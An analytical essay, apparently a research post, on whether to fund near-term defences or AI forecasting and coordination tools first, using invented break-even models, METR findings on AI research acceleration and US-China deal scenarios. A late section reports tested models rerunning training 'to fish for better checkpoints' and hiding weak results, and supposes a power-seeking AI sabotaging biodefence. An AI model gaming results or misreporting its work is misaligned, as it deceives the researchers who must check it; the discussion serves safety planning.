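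A simple invented model helps separate what the tools can do from what depends on politics. Suppose control of advanced AI is worth 100 and the United States has a 70% chance of winning a race for it, but the race has a probability $q$ of ending in a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. Racing is worth $70(1-q)$ to the United States and an equal deal is worth 50, so it should prefer the deal only when $q$ is above about 29%. China, with a 30% chance of winning, should prefer the deal whatever $q$ is. This fits the authors' view that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is behind.

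- A forecaster could change the American estimate of $q$. A president who puts it at 10% will race, and one who puts it at 40% will want the deal.
- Verification makes the deal worth what it promises. If the second president also sees a 40% chance that China will cheat undetected and leave the United States with 10, the deal is worth 34 and racing is worth 42.
- A negotiation tool could search for a division that both sides accept, but only if there is one. If China insisted on 60, $q$ would have to be above 43% before the United States agreed.

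In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the newsletter writer Dave Friedman argues that Plan A offers China the concessions Washington is least likely to accept, namely access to algorithms and time to catch up. He also argues that Beijing would see a deal that kept a large American lead as containment. Monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, he says, but it gives the state no reason to keep accepting the rule as power shifts. He would begin with narrower steps, such as crisis hotlines, limited access to declared civilian data centres and shared tests for specific catastrophic capabilities.

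The plan also relies more on politics than on tools. In the scenario, a series of alarming AI incidents persuades the American government to seek a deal. AI forecasters provide political will mainly in the 2030s, after the hardest decision, when voters and politicians use them to choose ambitious domestic policies. In a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, one author says that the plan probably won't happen because it depends on the US government changing course. The same author expects political will to grow as AI affects more of the world, but thinks secret projects become more dangerous if the deal starts late.

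Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Friedman adds that, by the authors' own analysis, the agreement would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years. If the chance of a deal is 10%, the chance of one that starts and stays intact for a decade is about 5%.

Diplomacy has moved a little since then. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. Their statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence". In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither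 side has explained how this will work. Compliance would be hard to verify, since confirming that a person really made a decision is much harder than counting chips.

Uncertainty about political will is still a reason to build verification early. Suppose an incident in 2028 makes both governments want a deal. If engineers start work on monitoring only then, it will be ready in 2029 or 2030, when the leaders may have left office or lost interest. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that CAISI help to lead a consortium that would prototype the technology and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. For a team choosing one general tool to build, a working part of that system looks like a better project than an assistant that looks for treaty terms, because the terms are of little use while neither side can check that the other is complying.

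### Could the tools do harm?

Plan A could make things worse if it fails. Under the deal, the world keeps building computing power but limits research, and a commenter compares the unused capacity to dry tinder. If the deal broke down, a race could restart with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Kokotajlo proposes destroying the data centres built under the deal if it collapses, which would return both sides to where they started. The plan therefore puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where they are easy to destroy. Friedman objects that a government might be tempted to seize or attack these valuable, exposed sites during a false alarm. That would recreate the advantage of moving first, which can rule out a stable deal.

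Tools for making binding commitments could also be used for extortion, as Forethought warns. In the territorial dispute without any first-strike advantage, B expects 30 from a war. If A could bind an AI to attack unless B accepted 31, B would give in and A would take 69. If B bound its own AI to demand 49 at the same time, the demands would total 118 and the two states would fight a war that neither wanted.

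80,000 Hours responds to worries about misuse by arguing that truly malicious people are probably uncommon, and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or from missing a better solution. It advises builders to avoid tools that favour harmful uses, and to spread access widely so that no small group gets far ahead. This is a fair reply for fact-checking and forecasting tools, but it works less well for commitment tools, because a state that wants more territory could use one for extortion without being unusually malicious.

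Some people hope that AI will enforce agreements between rivals. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that an AI in control of weapons might offer stronger guarantees of following fixed rules than any human institution could. The author admits that an agreement enforced this way would serve whoever held power when it was made. Leaders whose AIs were personally loyal to them could take what belonged to everyone else and make the arrangement permanent. Bayesian Investor replies that AI enforcement will still be weak when Plan A would need it, so neither the benefit nor the danger is likely to appear early.

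Epistemic tools carry a different risk, that people will come to trust the wrong ones. Forethought describes how a mediocre early tool could win users, recommend itself over its rivals and become hard to replace. Someone with an agenda could also build a tool that only appears neutral. If nobody can check a powerful tool's answers, it could mislead people without even its builders noticing. The danger is smaller for forecasting tools, which build up a public score, than for tools that judge disputed claims or philosophical questions. Forethought recommends tools that outsiders can audit, and suggests that groups with little money but good incentives could test other people's systems and publish the results.

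Forethought also argues that holding back may not help, since some tool will gain the advantage of being first whether or not careful people build one. That is a reason to move quickly on a fact-checker for the public. For a government tool, the slow adoption of forecasting matters more, because an agency that takes eight years to accept a good system may take just as long to give up a bad one. Officials should therefore see a record of the tool's past errors before they depend on it, which may be worth the added delay.

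## Which of this work can wait until AI does most of it?

A good tool can take years to win officials' trust, and faster programming won't shorten that much. But the programming may soon be cheap. If AI can build a forecaster in 2028 for a few thousand dollars, a team that spends this year building one by hand only gets it sooner. The same goes for defences that are mainly software. Whether people would rather start with the tools or the defences, this is a reason to work now on whatever AI will be least able to speed up.

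Suppose a project needs $L$ months of work that AI can speed up by a factor of $k$, and $C$ months of things that take as long as they take, such as trials, deliveries and votes. It then takes

$$\frac{L}{k} + C$$

months. With invented numbers, a program that searches software for flaws might need 12 months of programming and three months of trials with the people who maintain the software. A mask stockpile might need two months of planning and 34 months of building factories and filling warehouses. If AI that works ten times as fast as people arrives in a year, a team that waits for it has the program in month 16 instead of month 15, and the masks in month 46 instead of month 36. Waiting costs one month for the program and ten for the masks. It is still a gamble, because if the AI comes three years late, the program arrives in month 52.

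### Cotra's account of crunch time

Ajeya Cotra set out the best-known plan for using this labour in an interview with 80,000 Hours in October 2025. She says crunch time starts when AI does most or nearly all of the research at a leading AI company. Progress that people expected to take ten or twenty years might then take one or two. The first systems in this period might not be very dangerous, but far more capable ones could follow within months.

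During that interval, Cotra wants AI labour to shift from improving AI to protecting people, starting with alignment. Models that find flaws in weapons systems and power grids would also patch those flaws before attackers could exploit them. In biology, AI would help detect new pathogens, develop treatments and expand the production of protective equipment, perhaps with robots doing some of the manufacturing. In collective decision-making, AI might search for policies that most people could accept, or for terms that would keep the United States and China out of a war.

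The plan doesn't rule out slowing down. Cotra would like the transition to take ten or twenty years instead of one. She thinks of a pause as a matter of degree, since the share of AI labour that goes into improving AI can range from all to none.

Waiting works only if there is a period when AI is already very useful for safety work but people can still control it. Cotra thinks this period has to last at least about six months without an extraordinary slowdown, and that people have to notice it coming. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable in a few weeks, nobody would have time to redirect it to safety work. The order in which AI gains skills also matters. It might become very good at AI research while remaining poor at everything else, or learn to design viruses before it can devise countermeasures.

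Cotra expects AI to be weaker at tasks further from coding and machine-learning research, because developers can train AI best on results they can check quickly. In 2025, AI already greatly sped up her friends' machine-learning research, but it helped much less with her own work of weighing grants and thinking through unusual questions. She worries that AI's skill in negotiation, policy design and moral philosophy may lag in the same way, and the case for general tools relies on those skills.

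She gives two reasons for hope. Much alignment research looks like ordinary machine-learning research, so AI should be good at it early. Once AI is good at AI research, people can also direct it to fill the gaps in its own abilities. Filling those gaps probably requires examples of good negotiating or good policy judgement to train on, which somebody has to collect first.

She advises doing now what AI will be worst placed to do later. Her examples are stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines, which have long lead times, and making the public familiar with ideas. She thinks it takes years for an idea like a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI to become familiar enough that leaders would think of asking AI to work out the details.

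### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

At the time of that interview, Cotra expected AI to outperform the best human experts at any computer-based task in the early 2030s. She has since joined METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Evidence from late 2026 suggests this will happen sooner.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an investigation in which METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. On an index that combines many benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That ratio falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models, possibly because Anthropic's older scores understated what its models could do. METR guessed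 that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help competitors. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which Cotra expected AI to do best.

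Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers' own work must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. She did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows, taking an even split between the causes of progress for simplicity. If better algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress and more computing power the other half, and only the algorithms have sped up, then doubling the total means tripling the algorithms' half:

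$$0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 = 2.$$

Research takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes $3^2 = 9$ times as much labour. Cotra allows for computing power mattering less, which gives a range of four to nine. She raises her estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

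The result depends heavily on the starting figure. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the half that comes from algorithms has to speed up only 1.8 times, and labour a little over three times. Cotra calls her own estimate very uncertain.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI could do a whole piece of research without people. They gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked for a new training technique that would match one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of that technique's gains after correcting for its own method's slower speed, and it seems to have copied older techniques. Newer models that had probably seen the recent paper during training still didn't match its results.

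These results are consistent because AI can speed up expert researchers a great deal before it can replace them. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it soon might. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models.

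A charity shouldn't assume it will get a tenfold speed-up next year. Anthropic's researchers have unreleased models and a lot of computing power, and some AI researchers now spend $23,000 a day on coding agents. Still, a team that starts a long software project today should expect programming to become much cheaper before the project ends.

### Will anyone notice, and will anyone redirect the work?

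Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. So crunch time may already have begun, and the events of 2026 give some idea of how quickly the public would find out.

According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In a confidential version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and conceded that the true figure might be higher.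 METR published its findings on 5 November, 16 weeks after the July date. If crunch time lasts between six months and a year, a delay that long would take up between about a third and nearly two-thirds of it.

It may also get harder to notice how capable AI has become. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's own team had not expected a large acceleration.

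Cotra thinks the most likely way for the plan to fail is that companies don't redirect their AI labour, even if they notice in time. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might put only 100 of them on safety, because its competitors would be racing ahead. Wiblin notes that none of the companies has said what fraction it would move. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the exercise before METR reached any conclusion. The decision is little evidence of how Anthropic divides its computing power, but it means that nobody outside the company knows whether it is following the plan.

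Outside groups may struggle to buy AI labour when they want it most, because a company with a long lead might keep its best models to itself, or computing power might become too expensive for anyone not building AI. Cotra suggests that a funder could protect itself by holding shares in chip makers, or by owning chips that it rents out in normal times. Funders also need a faster way to decide. At Open Philanthropy, a grant could pass through as many as four layers of staff, none of whom were used to approving a billion dollars of AI labour for one kind of work. These preparations cost little, but they only help if they start before prices rise.

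### What Forethought expects to run short

In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought applies similar reasoning to tools that help people find out what is true. By 2026 the main limit on these tools was largely that nobody had put in the work to build them, whereas two years earlier it had been the quality of the models. Forethought expects AI to do more of that work, including the product design and the experiments, so that anyone with enough computing power can build strong tools quickly. The bottlenecks would then be computing power, whether the right people use and trust the tools, and whether developers can tell a tool that tracks the truth from one that merely satisfies its users.

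The change also affects who can build these tools. A good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, which Forethought thinks responsible groups tend to have more of. Anyone who can pay can get computing power, so responsible groups may be losing an advantage as AI takes over this work.

Forethought would start several things now:

- **Persuading funders.** AI companies, governments and large philanthropists may have to supply the computing power, and few of them treat these tools as a priority yet.
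- **Collecting data.** Examples of wise decisions, or recordings of how a research group argues its way to a conclusion, accumulate at human speed. Forethought also wants people to look for ways in which AI could generate its own training data and still learn what is true.
- **Working out how to check answers** where nobody can look up the truth, both in theory and by studying how today's tools fail.
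- **Getting early versions into use** where adoption is the main obstacle, even if they aren't very good yet.
- **Making tools open to inspection**, so that outsiders can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust.

In its 2025 roadmap, Forethought preferred good datasets to software built around one particular model, because the software can become useless when the model changes. An earlier generation of translation programs became useless in this way when deep learning arrived.

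Most of the work on this list is slow because it involves people. The data collection also addresses Cotra's worry about lagging skills, since a record of real negotiations made in 2027 would let human or AI researchers train a better AI negotiator in 2029.

### Six projects

The same test gives different answers for projects within each field.

| Project | What AI could do later | What AI can't hurry much | Verdict |
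|---|---|---|---|
| A new program for finding software flaws | Nearly all of it | Maintainers' time to check reports | Can wait |
| Getting patches installed in hospitals | Writing the software that tests patches | Staff approval, downtime, replacing old machines | Start now |
| A stockpile of masks | Some planning and design | Factories, warehouses, purchasing | Start now |
| Wastewater surveillance | Software that spots unfamiliar sequences | Sampling sites, and a record of what is normal | Start sampling now; most of the software can wait |
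| A general forecaster | Nearly all of it | Officials' habit of using one | Can wait |
| Verification for AI agreements | Drafting rules, searching records | Monitoring devices, a test site, both governments' confidence | Start now |

The flaw-finding program is the easiest to postpone, because Mozilla's experience with Firefox showed how quickly new models overtake old ones, and companies are paying for the work anyway. Defenders should still run today's models on their code, since attackers won't wait. In hospitals, the slow part is getting permission to change live systems. A team could start seeking permission with a simple tool built from existing models and replace the tool later.

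Biodefence has the most work that can't wait. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Masks and sampling sites depend on AI even less than experiments do. Wastewater surveillance also needs to start early, because a program written in 2029 can recognise an unusual mixture of sequences much more easily if someone has been recording the usual mixture since 2027.

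A charity has little reason to build a general forecaster, since specialised systems are less than a year ahead of ordinary models. It could buy one and work on getting a single ministry used to consulting it. Work on verification has to start early because it needs hardware, and because, as Cotra points out, people from both countries would probably still have to meet, talk and ratify whatever the AI proposed.

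Work can wait if people's time is worth more elsewhere for now. Waiting is a mistake if AI progress stalls, or if nobody pays to have AI do the work once it can. The second risk is lowest for the flaw finder and the forecaster, because companies sell them, so they are the safest to leave. It is much higher for wastewater software, which has few customers. A small grant to keep a few specialists working on that software would be a sensible precaution.

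### What if nobody can trust the AI?

This assumes that AI will do the later work honestly. In the interview, Wiblin suggested that alignment is the worst job to give to an AI that might be misaligned, and that other problems should be safer to hand over. Cotra disagreed, because an AI that wanted power would have reason to do every protective job badly. It might weaken biodefence to keep the option of threatening people with a pathogen. It might also sabotage tools that help people reason, because clearer thinkers would be more likely to realise it was misaligned.

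An AI can spoil the work without having hidden goals. Both models that Owen and Bye tested repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and one described this in its reasoning as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither model made clear in its write-up how little the methods had achieved, and the researchers had to check every result themselves.

Checking AI's work can remove much of the speed-up. If AI does a task in a tenth of the time but a person then spends a fifth of the original time checking it, the speed-up falls from tenfold to just over threefold, because the task now takes three tenths as long as before. Cotra points out that checking everything slows the work down, while checking nothing may give AI the means to take over. She is fairly optimistic about control techniques, which are ways to get useful work from an AI without trusting it,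 at least for early systems that aren't vastly more intelligent than their supervisors.

The danger varies across the six projects. Engineers can test a patch, and a laboratory can measure what a mask filters, without knowing the designer's motives. There is no such test for advice to a minister or the terms of a treaty. Forethought's worry about checking the truth is most serious for this kind of work, because developers may have to use one AI to judge another, and small errors in the judge could grow with each round. So general tools gain a great deal from cheap AI labour, but they would also be harmed most if that labour were unreliable.

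This strengthens the case for starting some work while people can still do it themselves. An AI that turns out to be untrustworthy in 2029 can't sabotage masks that are already in a warehouse. For verification, both governments would want inspection devices whose designs human engineers understood from the start. Research on how to check AI's work may be the hardest software project to postpone, because people will need its results before they can safely hand over the rest.

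## Which assumptions separate the two camps?

People who agree about how fast AI systems are learning to break into networks, and how slowly ministries adopt new methods, can still disagree about what to build first. The choice depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured. A small model, using only invented figures, shows roughly how much each one matters.

### A break-even model

Suppose the world faces an early risk $p_1$, such as an engineered pandemic in the next few years, and later risks that add up to $p_2$. A defence cuts the early risk by a fraction $d$ and does nothing about the later ones. A forecasting or coordination tool cuts the later risks by a fraction $m$, and cuts the early risk by the same fraction if people already rely on it when the first threat arrives. The two projects cost the same.

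Let the early risk be 2%, the defence's effect 20% and the later risks 10%. The defence removes a fifth of 2%, which is 0.4 percentage points. A tool that comes into use after the first threat can act only on the 10 points of later risk, so it matches the defence when

$$m = \frac{d\,p_1}{p_2} = \frac{0.4}{10} = 4\%.$$

If people adopt the tool before the first threat, it acts on all 12 points, and the break-even falls to $0.4/12$, or about 3.3%. A tool should come before the defence only if it does better than the break-even.

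The calculation so far credits the defence with its whole effect. If three quarters of that effect would have come anyway, because a company or a government would have built much the same thing, the team's own contribution is 0.1 points, and a late tool needs to cut the later risks by only $0.1/10$, or 1%. But if three quarters of the tool's effect would also have come anyway, its 10 points shrink to 2.5, and the break-even goes back to 4%. The discount changes the choice only when it is larger for one project than for the other.

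Each row of the table changes the starting case in one way.

| Assumption | Defence removes (points) | Tool acts on (points) | Break-even $m$ | Shift favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, tool adopted late | 0.4 | 10 | 4% | – |
| Tool adopted before the first threat | 0.4 | 12 | 3.3% | Tools, slightly |
| Three quarters of the defence's effect would have come anyway | 0.1 | 10 | 1% | Tools |
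| Half the early risk passes before the defence is ready | 0.2 | 10 | 2% | Tools |
| Early risk is 4% | 0.8 | 10 | 8% | Defences |
| Half the later risk is beyond influence before anyone uses the tool | 0.4 | 5 | 8% | Defences |
| An early disaster counts a tenth as much as a later one | 0.04 | 10 | 0.4% | Tools |

Adding the two risks is slightly wrong if the early disaster would end civilisation, because nobody would be left to face the later ones. Allowing for that lowers the 4% to about 3.7%, a much smaller change than most of those in the table.

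### When do the threats arrive?

People who expect serious attacks soon tend to favour defences. In the model, though, it hardly matters whether the tool comes into use before the first threat, because the early risk is only a sixth of the total. The size of the early risk and whether the defence will be ready matter much more.

A useful test for cyberattacks may be only months away, since an open-weight model that can break into a network like Zero Energy could appear by about May 2027. If such a model circulates for a year and serious break-ins don't become more common, people who want defences first should lower their estimate of the early risk. If criminals use it within weeks to get into well-protected hospitals, people who want general tools first should raise theirs.

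The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude about pandemic risk if someone repeated the Active Site laboratory trial and found that AI gave novices a fivefold uplift. They expected a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely in that case. In the model, doubling the early risk raises the share of later risk that a tool must remove to break even from 4% to 8%. That would change the mind of someone who thinks a tool can remove 5% of later risk, but not of someone who thinks it can remove 10%.

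The same exercise gives some hope that evidence can settle this part of the argument. Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the real trial's results, and their forecasts moved closer together after they also saw one another's.

### How long will AI progress take?

Slow AI progress favours general tools, because officials have time to get used to them. Suppose a tool needs five years to become routine, and is useless if transformative AI arrives first. Ord's *Broad timelines* gives a one in five chance of that, so the tool can act on 8 points of later risk instead of 10, and its break-even rises to 5%. The paper also reproduces Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, which has a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. On that forecast the tool is more likely than not to arrive too late, and its break-even is at least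 8%. The two forecasts cover somewhat different events, so the comparison is rough.

Very fast progress doesn't always favour patches and masks, however. Someone sure of a sudden intelligence explosion would put automated safety research ahead of both camps' favourite projects, and Forethought adds that they could reasonably leave most other challenges until superintelligent AI could help with them.

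People need to agree on what they are forecasting before they can change their minds about timelines. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel on which seven out of ten people expected AI to be able to do everything humans can do by 2030, yet eight out of ten expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When she pressed some of them, they fell back on a weaker definition of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), cites a 2023 survey with a similar problem. AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

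Cotra thinks the disagreement has persisted despite much discussion partly because each side has a ready way to dismiss the other's view. People who expect slow change point out that enthusiasts predicted a revolution from every earlier technology, while those who expect fast change reply that sceptics always assume bottlenecks. She wants both sides to write down near-term predictions and check them later. She also wants researchers to measure real output where AI use has gone furthest, for example in a solar-panel factory that had thoroughly adopted it.

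Sarma and colleagues suggest that everyone should shorten their timelines if AI finishes software projects of several weeks by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Outsiders would struggle to confirm the research automation, since Anthropic redacted much of what METR learned at the company this autumn. Cotra has proposed that companies regularly publish figures such as the share of code changes that AI both wrote and reviewed.

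People with short timelines may have to wait longer for evidence that they are wrong. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord thinks that if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, algorithmic improvements alone may not be enough to reach AGI. Sarma and colleagues warn that under the shortest timelines, leaders may have to make the most important decisions before any such evidence arrives.

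### How slow are the defences, and how slow are the users?

A long lead time can be a reason for or against putting a defence first. If half the early risk passes before the masks reach the warehouse, they do half as much good, and the break-even falls to 2%. If the risk is still rising when they arrive, as pandemic forecasts suggest, the long lead time is a reason to order them now and build the software later.

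Governments could test the lead time by paying manufacturers to run a surge exercise. If factories could increase mask output tenfold in two months, supporters of early stockpiles could safely spend some of the money elsewhere. Similarly, if hospitals still took half a year to install a critical patch that someone had already tested for them, people who think cyber defence is quick should treat it as a slow project and start it sooner.

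A long adoption lag counts against general tools, because $m$ depends on whether people use them. In the earlier example, where misjudgement caused half of all the risk, the tool removed either 12.5% of the total risk or only 2%, depending on how often officials consulted it in time and acted on it. The break-even is 4%. To reach it, officials have to consult the tool in time a little over one time in four and act on it at the same rate when they do, which changes the outcome in 8% of the cases where they would otherwise go wrong.

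A ministry could measure how often accurate forecasts improve its decisions by writing down its first view of each decision before it sees the forecast. In a hundred cases where an accurate forecast contradicts that first view, the forecast would improve about eight decisions at the break-even rate and four at the rate that removes only 2% of the risk. Chance could easily hide a difference that small, so one pilot should change people's views only a little. A pilot in which nobody changed a decision would be much stronger evidence against building the tools first.

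The way a forecasting question is asked may also affect how useful the answer is. Sarma and colleagues argue that leaders underuse forecasts partly because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening gives them little idea whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend forecasting what would happen under each option. AI forecasters have been weaker at these conditional questions, so progress on them would be a good reason to raise the estimate of $m$.

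### What would have happened anyway?

The discount for work that would happen anyway varies more within each camp than between the two. Suppose three quarters of the effect of a commercial flaw-finding program or a general forecaster would have come without charity, but only a tenth of the effect of a mask stockpile or a verification system. The other starting figures stay the same for every project.

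| Defence | General tool | Defence removes (points) | Tool acts on (points) | Break-even $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask stockpile | General forecaster | 0.36 | 2.5 | 14.4% |
| Flaw-finding program | Verification system | 0.1 | 9 | 1.1% |

The break-even is 13 times higher in the first pairing than in the second, although both compare a defence with a general tool. Someone who prefers defences with masks in mind may not disagree with someone who prefers general tools with treaty inspections in mind.

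Forethought finds it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important application forward by decades, since companies eventually notice what is valuable. A charity can judge how much it sped up an application by how soon a company releases an equivalent product. If that happens within six months, the charity should take credit only for that head start and any lasting effect it had. If no company has followed after three years, the charity was right to step in, unless nobody wanted the product.

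### How bad are early threats, and what remains open after them?

In the model, the relative harm of early and late threats matters more than anything else in the first table. If an early disaster matters a tenth as much as a later one, a tool has to cut the later risks by only 0.4%. People who care mostly about permanent catastrophes will therefore often favour general tools, unless they expect the early threat itself to be permanent.

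A partial reply is that a disaster people survive can still leave them less able to handle the next one. If it doubled the later risks from 10% to 20%, preventing 0.4 points of early disaster would also prevent 0.04 points of later catastrophe. That doubles the value of the defence in this case, but raises the break-even only to 0.8%. Early disasters would have to damage institutions very severely for this argument to overcome a tenfold difference in harm.

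Each real attack is evidence about recovery. If a large cyberattack closed many hospitals and most reopened within weeks, that would support treating such attacks as recoverable. Strong evidence that mirror bacteria could survive and spread outside a laboratory should instead move people towards biological defences, because the damage from this early threat might be permanent.

The case for building general tools first also assumes that important decisions will still be open when the tools come into use. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives several reasons not to leave some challenges to aligned superintelligence, including windows of opportunity that close early, precedents that shape later choices, and time lags. Another is the veil of ignorance, since people may accept fair rules more readily before they know who will benefit. If most of the important decisions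 will close within a few years, a tool that takes five years to win trust will come too late for them, and quick defences look better. If they stay open into the 2030s, general tools look better.

A tool built for one time-limited opportunity has a deadline, just as a defence does. The dialogue on AI that the United States and China agreed to in September is an obvious candidate for such a tool. If the dialogue produced a binding text or collapsed before any negotiator had used an AI tool or relied on a new way of verifying compliance, supporters of general tools should conclude that the tools came too late for at least one important decision.

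### Ord's case for planning across all the dates

Nobody can settle all of these questions before choosing. In *Broad timelines*, Ord warns against two ways of using uncertainty as an excuse. The first is to pick whichever date is convenient, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The second is to wait until the uncertainty clears, which probably won't happen until it is too late for anything but a crude response.

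Ord recommends planning for the whole range of possible dates. To show how wide that range is, he breaks Kokotajlo's forecast down by US presidential term. It gives a 28% chance that AI of that kind arrives during the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Although Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, a plan that considered only his most likely term would ignore nearly two thirds of the probability.

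Ord gives different advice to different groups. He wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for AI arriving early. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly against an early arrival, and he worries that they may have gone further and bet on it. He would like them to do more work that pays off slowly, such as founding research fields, training students and rising through large organisations. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for the chance that AI arrives first.

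Wiblin suggests that allowance might be 20% or even 50% of a five-year project's expected value, which matters little if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the quick alternative. Ord wants somebody to cover each period, rather than each person to hedge against every date. He therefore thinks people who can achieve something now should carry on, and people with a rare chance to build an institution shouldn't abandon it.

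A funder could follow Ord's advice to mix projects that help soon with projects that help later and still fund only defences, because each camp has both kinds. Among defences, installing software patches in hospitals helps soon, while cleaning the air in most public buildings takes longer. Among forecasting and coordination tools, a forecaster in one minister's office might help within months, but inspection devices for a treaty could take years.

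### When is "do both" an answer?

The usual reason to split money between two causes is that each extra pound does less than the one before. Under the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt assumed for problems of unknown difficulty, a field should spend in proportion to how much each cause matters. Suppose defences deserve a weight of 60 and general tools a weight of 40, and the field spends $x$ and $y$ on them. The last pound does equal good in both places when

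$$\frac{60}{x} = \frac{40}{y},$$

which gives a 60:40 split.

Uncertainty about which project is better does not by itself justify splitting money between them. Suppose there is a 70% chance that defences are the better choice, and that the better project does three units of good per pound while the other does one. The expected good per pound is $0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 1 = 2.4$ units for defences, 1.6 for tools, and 2.0 for an even split. If returns don't diminish, the split gives up a sixth of the expected good to guarantee that some money goes to the better project. Ord lists choosing a plan to minimise regret, when another would do more good, among the common mistakes in thinking about AI timelines.

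Even when the field should fund both, each funder may also do best to fund only one. Suppose the field will spend £1 billion and should put £600 million into defences and £400 million into general tools. Others have already committed £700 million to defences and £100 million to tools. A funder with £20 million should then spend all of it on tools, even if it thinks defences matter more. If the existing commitments were reversed, it should spend all of it on defences.

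"Do both" doesn't answer the question for a team that can build only one thing, or for a funder deciding on its next small grant. Nor does it answer the question for a large funder that doesn't say how much would go to each, because a 95:5 split and a 50:50 split both count as doing both. A useful answer specifies how much should go to each, accounts for what others are spending, and lists the observations that would change the split.

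Those observations are better treated as occasions to reconsider policy than as automatic triggers for changing it. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests meant to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They recommend some investments whatever the timeline, including technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. For dangerous capabilities, they advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. This advice partly supports each camp. It also makes sense to treat the two cases differently, because the capacity to evaluate and coordinate stays useful if the forecast dates are wrong, while a dangerous capability does harm whenever it arrives.

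### Projects that serve both aims

A few projects belong to both camps. Forecasts of attacks are the clearest example, because a forecast that guides the choice of defence can add a substantial share of the protection the defence itself provides. In the starting case, suppose a government can afford only one of two defences against the early threat. One would cut the risk by 20% and the other by 5%, but the government doesn't know which is which. If it chooses at random, it has an even chance of losing 0.3 points of protection. An accurate forecast is therefore worth 0.15 points on average, more than a third of what the better defence achieves.

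In its study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how particular safeguards, such as compulsory DNA screening, would change the risk. The study is a model for this kind of work because a minister can act on those estimates more easily than on the probability of an epidemic alone.

Forecasts of cyberattacks can also be checked quickly. A forecaster could estimate which newly published flaws criminals will exploit within a month, and a hospital could patch those first. Security teams already use simpler scores for this, so the gain would come from better accuracy and matching the forecast to each hospital's equipment. Enough flaws are published for a forecaster to build a track record within a year, which it couldn't do for rare catastrophes. Hospital managers would also get used to acting on probabilities, and the lack of that habit is one reason general tools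 are adopted slowly.

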